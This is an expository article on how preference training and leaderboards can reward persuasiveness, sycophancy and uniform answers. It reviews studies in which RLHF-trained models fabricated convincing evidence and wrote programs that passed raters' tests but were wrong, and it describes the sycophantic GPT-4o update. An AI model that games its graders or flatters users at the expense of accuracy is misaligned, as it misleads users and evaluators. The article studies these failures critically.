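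Fresh prompts test whether a gain extends beyond prompts the developer has already seen. They may be harder or easier than the originals, so an unchanged older model should answer both sets for comparison. Suppose a new model beats the older one on 62% of the original prompts but only 54% of fresh prompts of the same kind. With enough prompts to rule out chance, that drop suggests overfitting. However, fresh prompts won't reveal tuning to the voters' tastes unless different people judge the answers.

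The evaluator should also test exactly what users will get. Arena now removes a model if the public version differs from the one it tested before release. It also lets the developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. A customer who uses different instructions may see different behaviour, and should test the model with their own.

Developers should disclose how many variants they tried, including training checkpoints they never submitted to a leaderboard. On 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the best score among ten equally good checkpoints could be up to 3.4 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller if the checkpoints tend to win on the same prompts. A team can avoid this inflation by choosing the checkpoint on half of the prompts and reporting its score on the other half.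 Readers can correct a published score only roughly, and only if they know how many variants the developers tried.

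## Checking whether preferred answers are true and honest

New votes and held-out judges can expose an inflated score only if they catch errors the original raters missed. Some errors are hard for almost everyone to see, so training on human approval may make a model better at seeming right. A second group of raters would then approve of its answers as readily as the first.

### How approval can rise without accuracy

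Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve of 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The approval rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%

If a model is correct 50% of the time, and raters approve of 80% of its correct answers and 40% of its wrong ones, its overall approval is 60%. Training that raises accuracy to 60% raises approval to 64%. Training that instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve of 60% of them, raises approval to 70% while accuracy stays at 50%. A reward model fitted to these raters' choices can't separate gains in accuracy from gains in persuasiveness, and here it would give the larger reward to the change that doesn't improve accuracy.

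A model probably learns whichever is easier, being accurate or persuading the rater. Training should improve accuracy when the model can find the right answer and the rater can recognise it. If the question is too hard for the model, or the rater has too little time to check the answer, training may only be able to make answers more persuasive.

### Three minutes to check an answer

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect by measuring approval and accuracy on the same answers. They chose two tasks that have known correct answers but take a person a long time to check.

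In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two options and argued for it. In the programming task, a DeepSeek coding model of the same size wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests (34 on average).

The team trained the reading model in two separate runs, one with a reward model fitted to people's ratings of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. It rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

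Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then had three minutes to judge each reading-comprehension answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training. Each task used 250 questions. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

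| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True accuracy barely changed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later re-examined the study in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and reported that accuracy fell from about 52% to about 50% when the reward came from Arena votes. In programming, it started at about 35%.

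In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the raters' error rate by 14.4. Accuracy stayed roughly constant, so these figures are consistent with all the extra approval going to wrong programs. In the first reading run, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing.

Raters' comments help explain how the answers misled them. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but after training the evidence was more convincing and the arguments contradicted themselves less. Wrong programs written before training typically failed the first test a rater wrote, while those written after training could pass every test the rater tried. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but a rater caught its mistake at once.

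Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Accuracy rose, and raters accepted far fewer additional wrong answers, so the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning in general.

The study is limited by its small, now obsolete models and by its raters, who judged answers only as right or wrong and worked under time pressure. Neither task was open-ended in the sense of having many acceptable answers.

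### The missing pages

The experiment also had a problem that the paper didn't mention. Chandna and colleagues read the code and found that during training, the model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. So the model usually had no way to become more accurate, and the reward models couldn't have detected an improvement. In Chandna and colleagues' own runs with this code, the trained model gave the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

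They then repeated the run that used Arena votes. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* They argue that shortened inputs are common outside the largest laboratories, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters without time to read a long source. The second point is fair, since people often judge answers about documents they haven't read. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model being trained, which few developers would do on purpose.

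The rerun involved no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. It also covered only one of the three setups. In programming, the shortening affected about a third of the prompts, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the shortening explained most of the effect there.

Training on approval can teach a model to persuade when neither the model nor the grader has access to the truth. The two studies don't show how often ordinary preference training meets that condition.

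In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one of the paper's benchmarks, the trained model also used more misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with literally true statements). An unverified claim can still be correct, so this is weaker evidence about accuracy than Wen and colleagues' error rates would be without the problem in the code.

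### Why agreement earns a reward

Raters may also like a false answer because it agrees with them. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, 2026) point out that researchers use the word for anything from accepting a false claim to praising someone too much, which makes results hard to compare.

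In early evidence from preference data, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) build on that finding to work out when training makes sycophancy worse. They start from the formula behind DPO, in which probabilities scale with exp(r/β).

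Say a user states a false belief and the starting model agrees with it 20% of the time, which is odds of 1 to 4. If every agreeing answer earns a reward 0.5 higher than every correcting one, and β is 0.1, training multiplies those odds by exp(5), or about 148. The model then agrees 97% of the time. If the correcting answers earn 0.5 more instead, the odds shrink by the same factor and the model agrees about once in 600 times. The sign of the difference in reward therefore determines the direction. (When rewards vary within each group, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the direction.)

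The sign doesn't simply follow the majority of raters' choices, because a Bradley–Terry reward reflects how strong each preference is, and a few strong preferences can outweigh many weak ones. For example, if raters compare an agreeing and a correcting answer in ten equally common pairs, 55% might prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs and only 5% in the tenth. The agreeing answer wins nine of the ten pairs, but the average of ln(share for agreeing / share for correcting) is about −0.11, so the reward favours correction.

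Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score answers higher for agreeing with a user's mistake than for correcting it. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement on the prompts where the reward favoured it and reduced agreement on the rest.

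These reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts. The overall effect of training can still be bad, and in the same study a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Shapira and colleagues also suggest, without testing it, that the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief is likely to put it in the question and then prefer the answer that repeats it. Arena's visitors vote on answers to their own prompts. Hired raters judging other people's prompts might make fewer such mistakes, but they would know less about what the user wanted.

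### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy in a product is an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025 and started a full rollback four days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that offline evaluations before the release, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users given the new model with those of users who had the old one. Judging by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, the people who tried the update seemed to like it.

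Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so it weighed that impression against good results elsewhere. It launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company's first statement on the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives figures or isolates the effect of any one change, so outsiders can't tell how much the new reward contributed.

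Even so, a sycophantic model passed the kind of preference comparison that many benchmarks rely on. User feedback helped reveal the problem within days of the full release, but only after the update had reached a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before launches and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

### Liking an answer and being helped by it

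Later experiments measured both how people rate sycophantic answers and how the answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions.

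| | Imagined disputes | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | 43–62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 21–28% lower | 10% lower |

The table compares people who received endorsement with people who received criticism. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher in quality. They also trusted the source more and were more willing to return to it. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement.

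Stanford (2026) reports that participants were equally likely to call flattering and non-flattering AIs objective, which suggests that they didn't notice the flattery. The flattering replies rarely told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language.

The experiments did not include a neutral reply, so part of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. For the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. The results for imagined disputes avoid this problem if the Reddit verdicts are reliable, but people may respond differently to a dispute they only imagine.

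These were also single conversations. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, studied longer use, including a three-week experiment with a representative US sample. Sycophantic AI gave people emotional support straight away, but over time it changed how they approached their closest relationships. A vote taken right after an answer would reflect the support but not the later drawback.

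Fact-checking should help if raters choose false answers because they can't spot the errors, but not if they would choose them anyway. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, registered an experiment in May that can distinguish these two cases. Eight hundred people answer multiple-choice questions, then rate AI answers that are randomly right or wrong and randomly agree or disagree with their own. Half learn the correct answer before rating, and the other half learn it afterwards.

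If people who know the truth rate wrong answers that agree with them higher than wrong answers that don't, ignorance can't be the reason. In the pilot, people who knew the truth rated these two kinds of wrong answer at least 0.62 standard deviations apart. The registration doesn't say which kind they rated higher, but it was presumably the answers that agreed with them. An evaluator could use the same design in a small study of factual answers with little extra effort.

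### Arena's factuality leaderboard

In July 2026, Arena began offering a ranking that combines human votes with automatic fact-checking. The standard leaderboard still leaves factuality out, and visitors have to turn on the new ranking.

Arena picks battles at random and breaks each answer into single claims. It keeps only objective, unambiguous claims that a web search could settle, such as a politician's age but not an opinion about the politician's record. Automated search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims with verified labels. An answer's factuality is the average over its claims, and a comparison between two answers gives a fractional win:

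result for A = σ((average for A − average for B) / T)

The constant T is set so that these results vary as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, for example, an answer that averages 0.95 against one that averages 0.75 would get σ(2), or 88% of a win.

If only one answer makes checkable claims, Arena records a tie when they are true on the whole and a loss for that answer when they are false. If neither does, the battle counts only through its human vote. A composite Bradley–Terry model then fits one score per model to both kinds of result, by minimising

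(1 − w) × loss on votes + w × loss on factuality

plus a small penalty that stabilises the fit. The factuality weight w is 25% by default.

By launch, Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims. About 1.3 million came from 130,000 battles on the main text leaderboard, and the rest came from its search leaderboard. The checker labelled 87% of the claims in the text battles as true.

As the factuality weight increases, OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply. Newer versions weren't always more factual. The Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual in July 2026, and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, remained Anthropic's most factual Opus model until Opus 4.8 came out.

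Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when factuality was included in the score. Arena found a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, so these losses don't show that popularity comes at the expense of accuracy. When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one tend to be closer to average on the other, so including the second measure lowers their scores.

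### What the 25% weight decides

For two models compared only with each other, the composite fit reduces to a weighted average. Suppose A wins 60% of the votes against B but only 40% of the factuality comparisons. A's combined win rate is

0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

so its lead shrinks from 70 points on Arena's scale to 35. To cancel A's lead completely, B would have to win 80% of the factuality comparisons. At a weight of 25%, a lead in factuality must be three times as large as a lead in votes to offset it.

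Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* describes the aim as a balance between keeping unfactual models from scoring high and respecting people's preferences. Whether the weight achieves this depends on how far apart the models are in votes. A model with 60% of the votes could lose three-quarters of its factuality comparisons and stay just ahead. The weight matters much more near the top, where models often split the votes almost evenly. A model with 52% of the votes falls behind if it wins less than 44% of the factuality comparisons.

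No calculation can show that 25% is the right weight. Someone who wants help with a short story might reasonably prefer a weight of zero, and someone asking about drug doses might want far more than 25%. Arena's method allows other weights, and its launch post shows how scores change with the weight, but the leaderboard offers only the default.

How claims are averaged also affects the ranking. A wrong date counts as much as a wrong drug dose. An answer with one true claim and one false claim averages about 50%, but adding eight obvious truths would raise it to about 90% without correcting the false one.

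### How good is the checker?

Arena's description of the method gives no error rate for the checker. Arena does say the probabilities are calibrated, so about 70% of the claims given a 70% chance of being true should be true. But calibration alone doesn't make a checker useful. If 87% of claims are true, a checker that gave every claim an 87% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would be no help in comparing models.

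Random mistakes by the checker would do limited harm. If it misjudged 5% of true claims and 5% of false ones, models whose claims are really 92% and 87% true would score 87.8% and 83.3%, which narrows the gap slightly but keeps the order. Mistakes that affect some models more than others are a bigger risk. For example, true claims about obscure subjects may be hard to confirm on the web, and a checker that marked them down would penalise models that give specialist detail. Arena warns that the checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find most useful.

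An evaluator who wants to rely on this ranking, or build a similar one, should have specialists check a few hundred claims for each model without seeing the automatic checker's verdicts. The share of true claims that the automatic checker rejects and the share of false claims that it accepts should each be about the same for every model.

Even a perfect checker would miss much of what this section has covered. About a quarter of text battles contain no checkable claims, and battles over the question about a colleague who takes credit would often be among them. A reply that tells the user they are entirely blameless can pass, because a web search couldn't settle whether that is true. Arena's definition of factuality also excludes statements about the conversation itself, such as an agent's claim to have run a test.

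### When preference favours the truth

Preference training often makes models more accurate. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3 when working from a text in the prompt. The rise from 49% to 72% in Chandna and colleagues' study came from a reward model fitted to general human preferences, without an answer key. Arena's voters and the graduate students who checked facts also preferred the same model overall.

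In several of these cases, the grader could see the evidence. InstructGPT's contractors had the source text in the prompt, and Chandna and colleagues' reward model had the whole passage. When Wen and colleagues' reward models lacked the passage, accuracy didn't improve. A team that trains or evaluates on preferences can give its raters the relevant source and time to read it.

The team should also report how often raters approve of wrong answers before and after training. If overall approval rises from 60% to 70% and raters accept no more wrong answers than before, the gain is probably real. To test for sycophancy, the team can describe the same dispute to the model twice, once from each side. If the model tells each side that they did nothing wrong, it has failed at least once, and the team can tell this without deciding who was right.

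## Checking variety of answers and disagreement between people

The tests described so far score one answer at a time, and most of them pool everyone's votes. A win rate calculated this way can't show whether a model can give more than one good answer. It also can't show whether a nearly even vote came from people who saw little difference between the answers or from groups who had opposite preferences.

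### Measuring variety

Suppose two models each answer the question about a colleague who takes credit ten times, and someone sorts the answers by their main advice.

| Main advice | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| talk to the colleague in private | 8 | 7 |
| send the manager a weekly note | 2 | 1 |
| raise it in a team meeting | 0 | 2 |

The simplest measure of variety is the number of different ideas, which is two for X and three for Y. This count ignores how unevenly the answers are spread across those ideas. A second useful measure is the chance that two answers from the same model give the same advice. X's ten answers form 45 pairs, and 29 of them match (64%). For Y, 22 pairs match (49%).

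Similarity across models is calculated the same way, but each pair has one answer from each model. Of the 100 possible pairs, 8 × 7 + 2 × 1 = 58 match. Someone who has asked Y and wants a second opinion is therefore more likely to get the same advice by asking X (58%) than by asking Y again (49%).

A model can get a higher win rate by giving less varied answers. Suppose model Y recommends a private talk in 70% of its answers and one of two alternatives in the rest. Raters prefer the private talk to either alternative 60% of the time, and split evenly when both answers give the same advice. A model that always recommends a private talk then beats Y in 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 60% = 53% of comparisons, so it looks like an improvement even though it only ever gives one piece of advice. If a judge model always picks the answer most raters prefer, the figure rises to 65%.

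### What training removes

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues gave early evidence on how RLHF affects variety in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised training alone. A measure of logical contradictions between summaries showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on models trained to follow instructions.

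In this experiment, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model reduced variety further and also lowered quality. Judging by the ideal solution behind DPO, the stronger penalty should have preserved variety.

Newer evidence comes from Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version from every stage of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's variety.

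| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised training | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Think (reasons first) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |

Preference training is therefore only one cause of lost variety, and for Think it was a minor one. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's early loss to its supervised examples, which came from just two other models. On story prompts, both versions lost about 63% of their variety, but the win rate didn't reflect this, as GPT-4.1 mini preferred their stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time.

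Some of the loss of variety is welcome, since part of an untrained model's variety comes from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 83% of the fall in variety remained on a test of checkable instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. The result also depends on how variety is measured. Think's stories used far more varied wording than the original model's, but their meanings were more alike, so counting different words would have shown an increase in variety.

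### NoveltyBench

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of these and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answered every prompt ten times. A small classifier then grouped the answers, treating two as different only if someone who had read one would benefit from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names, for example, count as the same answer.

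The benchmark also has a usefulness score, which assumes that after each answer a user has an 80% chance of asking for another. A repeated idea scores zero, and a new idea scores its quality (1 to 10) times a weight that shrinks with each answer. The weight is 0.224 for the first answer and 0.179 for the second, and all ten weights add up to 1. A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times therefore scores only 2.24 out of 10.

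| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Within a family, smaller models often gave more varied answers. But variety alone isn't much use. Llama 3.2 1B gave the largest number of different answers but scored low on usefulness, presumably because many of them were poor. The classifier agreed with human labels on only 79% of test pairs (71% according to an appendix), so small gaps between models mean little. Larger gaps, such as two ideas versus six, are less likely to be due to classifier error.

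For comparison, eight of the researchers answered the 100 prompts they had written. They named eight different cars when asked for the best one to get in 2023, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers the paper prints. However, this compares eight people with one model, and one person asked eight times would probably also repeat themselves. Zhang and colleagues concede that they don't know how much variety users want. But a popular model advises millions of people, so even if each is happy with one consistent answer, they may all get the same one.

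### Artificial Hivemind

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also looked for similarity across models. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from real users, chose 100, and had more than 70 models answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score near 0.

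Among the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between a model's own answers to the same question exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some answers shared exact wording. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both advertised a phone case with the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our", and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In the announcement by the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), Yulia Tsvetkov, one of the researchers, warned of shared blind spots and correlated errors.

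The similarity figures are hard to interpret, however, because the paper compared them with pairs of answers to different questions. Those pairs score 0.1 to 0.2, and almost any two sensible answers to the same question will score higher. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers of 43 models to find a fairer reference point. Pairs of answers to the same question that expressed clearly different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the first comparison suggested. Jiang and colleagues' revised paper describes their reference point as only a guide to the scale.

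Sorting answers by idea shows that the 43 models, when asked for a metaphor about time, compared it to a river in 90.2% of answers. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 mostly newer models, the share was 80.5%, and time was among the least varied of the 12 topics. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the 43 models' answers, although Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters, "river" and "weaver".

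People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so 80% might be close to what human writers would produce. This is unknown because neither study has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect one, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Scoring answers that divide people

If several answers are equally good, a reward model or judge should score them about equally. To test this, Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared people's average verdicts with scores from several models, including six leading reward models and four judge models. The scores tracked people's verdicts noticeably less well when answers were of similar quality or when raters disagreed.

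Part of this drop would occur with any judge, including a human, because chance accounts for more of the remaining differences when answers have nearly the same average rating. One way to check this would be to split the 25 raters into two groups and measure how well one group's averages predict the other's on the same answers. If that correlation falls as far, the drop isn't due to a flaw in the models.

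Even a small error in a reward model matters once a language model trains on it, because training amplifies gaps in reward. Suppose 13 of 25 people prefer one of two answers that were equally likely before training. An accurate reward model would score them only 0.08 apart, and with β = 0.1, both answers would remain common after training. If the reward model wrongly scored them 0.5 apart, the less popular answer would almost disappear.

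### Asking for variety, and training for it

The easiest remedy is to ask for more variety. In NoveltyBench, telling models to give novel answers helped only slightly. Keeping the earlier answers in the conversation and asking for a different one made three leading models' answers roughly as varied as the human group's. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that instructions such as "avoid clichés" spread answers out in embedding space but didn't significantly increase the number of different ideas.

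Karouzos and colleagues conclude that methods applied after training can't restore variety on their own. Their evidence is narrower, since they only tested switching off a model's reasoning, which didn't restore it. Still, it would be better if models offered alternatives by default, because otherwise a user has to know to ask for them.

Several training methods aim to make answers more varied. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* and *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) use reinforcement learning to improve quality and variety together, and *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) tests its method on NoveltyBench's 100 hand-written prompts.

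*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) describes a training method in which the developer sets a target for how often each point of view should appear, such as half the answers favouring a private talk and half favouring keeping a record. Training then maximises reward while keeping the mix close to the target, as measured by a judge model. In theory, this changes only how often each view appears, and the best answers within each view keep the same relative likelihood as under ordinary RLHF. In the experiments, reward for one quality rose while the mix of views on another quality moved towards its target. Choosing the target still requires deciding whose views should count.

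### Opposite rankings behind one score

Suppose 100 people compare two models on family and career questions. Model A tends to advise people to put their own goals first, and model B tends to advise them to put family first.

| Voters | Share choosing A | A's lead on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|
| first group (60 people) | 70% | +147 points |
| second group (40 people) | 25% | −191 points |
| everyone | 52% | +14 points |

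The two models look nearly equal on the pooled score, although each group has a clear favourite. If the groups were the same size, A would get 47.5% and B would lead, so a leaderboard's order can change just because different people visit the site.

### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recorded who gave each rating. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them about personal values or controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, the participant rated answers from up to four models on a sliding scale. Some of the participants also took part in the 2025 follow-up described earlier.

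The rankings depended on who voted and what they discussed. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size rose seven in Africa. Zephyr, another small model, did well on controversial topics but not when participants could choose any topic. Some of these differences may be noise, since the order of the top ten varied quite a lot even between random samples of 100 people.

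In the US sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being someone's first choice among four models. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but most people still preferred one of the other three.

These models are all obsolete, and the participants all wrote in English, but the prompts remain useful. Karouzos and colleagues used them to test the Think version of Olmo 3 and found that it had lost 78% of the original model's variety, more than its average loss across all tasks.

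### Community Alignment

PRISM's participants could choose only among the answers models gave them. To test how much this matters, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between a standard Llama answer and three others selected to express different values, with one from each end of a scale and one balanced.

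The analysis used two scales. One runs from religion and tradition to reason and social change, and the other from economic and physical security to individual autonomy. People's choices varied widely in every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the corner for reason and autonomy, which contained only 41% of people's scores.

The survey probably overstates how much people differ, because each person saw only about seven prompts per scale, if the prompts were evenly divided. With so few prompts, the scores of people choosing at random among the three selected answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. But chance can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

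A narrow range of answers also limits what anyone can learn from votes. When a model wrote four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included one with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. Zhang and colleagues then asked for all four answers at once, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%. Models fine-tuned to favour a particular value barely changed when they trained on ordinary sets of answers, but beat their original versions about 70–90% of the time after training on the varied sets. (The same judge model labelled the training data and graded the results.)

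The team used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons aren't in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where people disagree.

### Separate scores, voting rules or steering

Publishing a score for each group would expose the split in the example of 60 and 40 people. The main objection is that someone has to choose the groups, and scores for the obvious ones, such as countries, may hide just as much disagreement. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people within each country differed so widely that a national average would describe few of them well. Smaller groups would be more uniform, but their scores would be less precise. If 300 votes are split among ten groups, each group's win rate has a margin of error of about ±18 points.

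Separate scores also don't determine which model to release, but a developer can adopt an explicit voting rule to decide. PRISM's rule ranks models by how much time someone would spend at each if they kept moving from model to model, usually towards one that beats the current one. Arena's pooled Bradley–Terry fit is also a voting rule, though few people think of it as one. But reasonable rules can pick different winners, as in this example with average ratings out of 10.

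| Model | Group of 60 | Group of 40 | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 5.2 |
| B | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

If everyone votes according to their group's ratings, a majority vote picks A. B has the highest average rating, and a rule that protects the less satisfied group picks C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pairwise votes would rank A first and B last, because those votes don't record how strongly people feel. Average ratings do reflect this, but they are only meaningful if one person's 8 means the same as another's.

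An average rating can also rise while a minority is left worse off. Kirk and colleagues simulated 100 people from PRISM's US sample choosing one model for everyone. The models chosen by 100 white participants had a higher average rating across the whole population than those chosen by a representative 100, but they left non-white participants worse off. An explicit rule makes this trade-off visible, but people still have to agree on the rule.

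If users can steer a model, its developer does not have to choose one set of values for everyone. A user could ask for advice that puts family first, and the developer's default would matter less. However, ordinary training may make models harder to steer. Dierking and colleagues trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individual autonomy over the interests of the group. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to.

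The models usually failed because they could no longer identify which answer matched the instruction. Much less often, they could identify it but refused to give it. Extra training on identifying the matching answer alone restored much of the lost ability and left their default behaviour mostly unchanged. The loss may be smaller in real products, because these experiments were deliberately one-sided and commercial training mixes many goals.

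A developer who relies on steering can measure how much preference training weakens it by giving the model the same questions under two opposite instructions, before and after training. Dierking and colleagues count a question as a success only if the model follows both instructions. If each instruction were scored separately, a model that always took the same side would pass half the time.

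## Comparing preference scores with tests of safety and conduct

A developer can choose whose preferences to train on, but a preference score still measures only what people thought of an answer. If the models people like also tended to be truthful, hard to misuse and careful with other people's files, the score would be indirect evidence of those qualities too. A broad comparison from 2024 suggests that this relationship holds for some kinds of safety test but not others, and that general capability explains much of the pattern.

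### A single score for capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined in *Safetywashing* whether benchmarks presented as tests of safety measure anything other than capability. Safetywashing is their word for misrepresenting a gain in capability as progress on safety. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and rescaled the scores on each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. Benchmarks on which the same models score well get large weights, because adding their scores together increases the differences between models. With only two such benchmarks, each would have a weight of 0.71, so a model with rescaled scores of 1.0 and 0.6 would have a combined score of 0.71 × (1.0 + 0.6)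 = 1.1.

This sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' scores. Llama 3 70B, for example, had a capability score of 4.58, and Llama 2 7B had −1.86. Ren and colleagues then adjusted the safety benchmarks so that higher scores meant safer models, and calculated each benchmark's rank correlation with the capability score.

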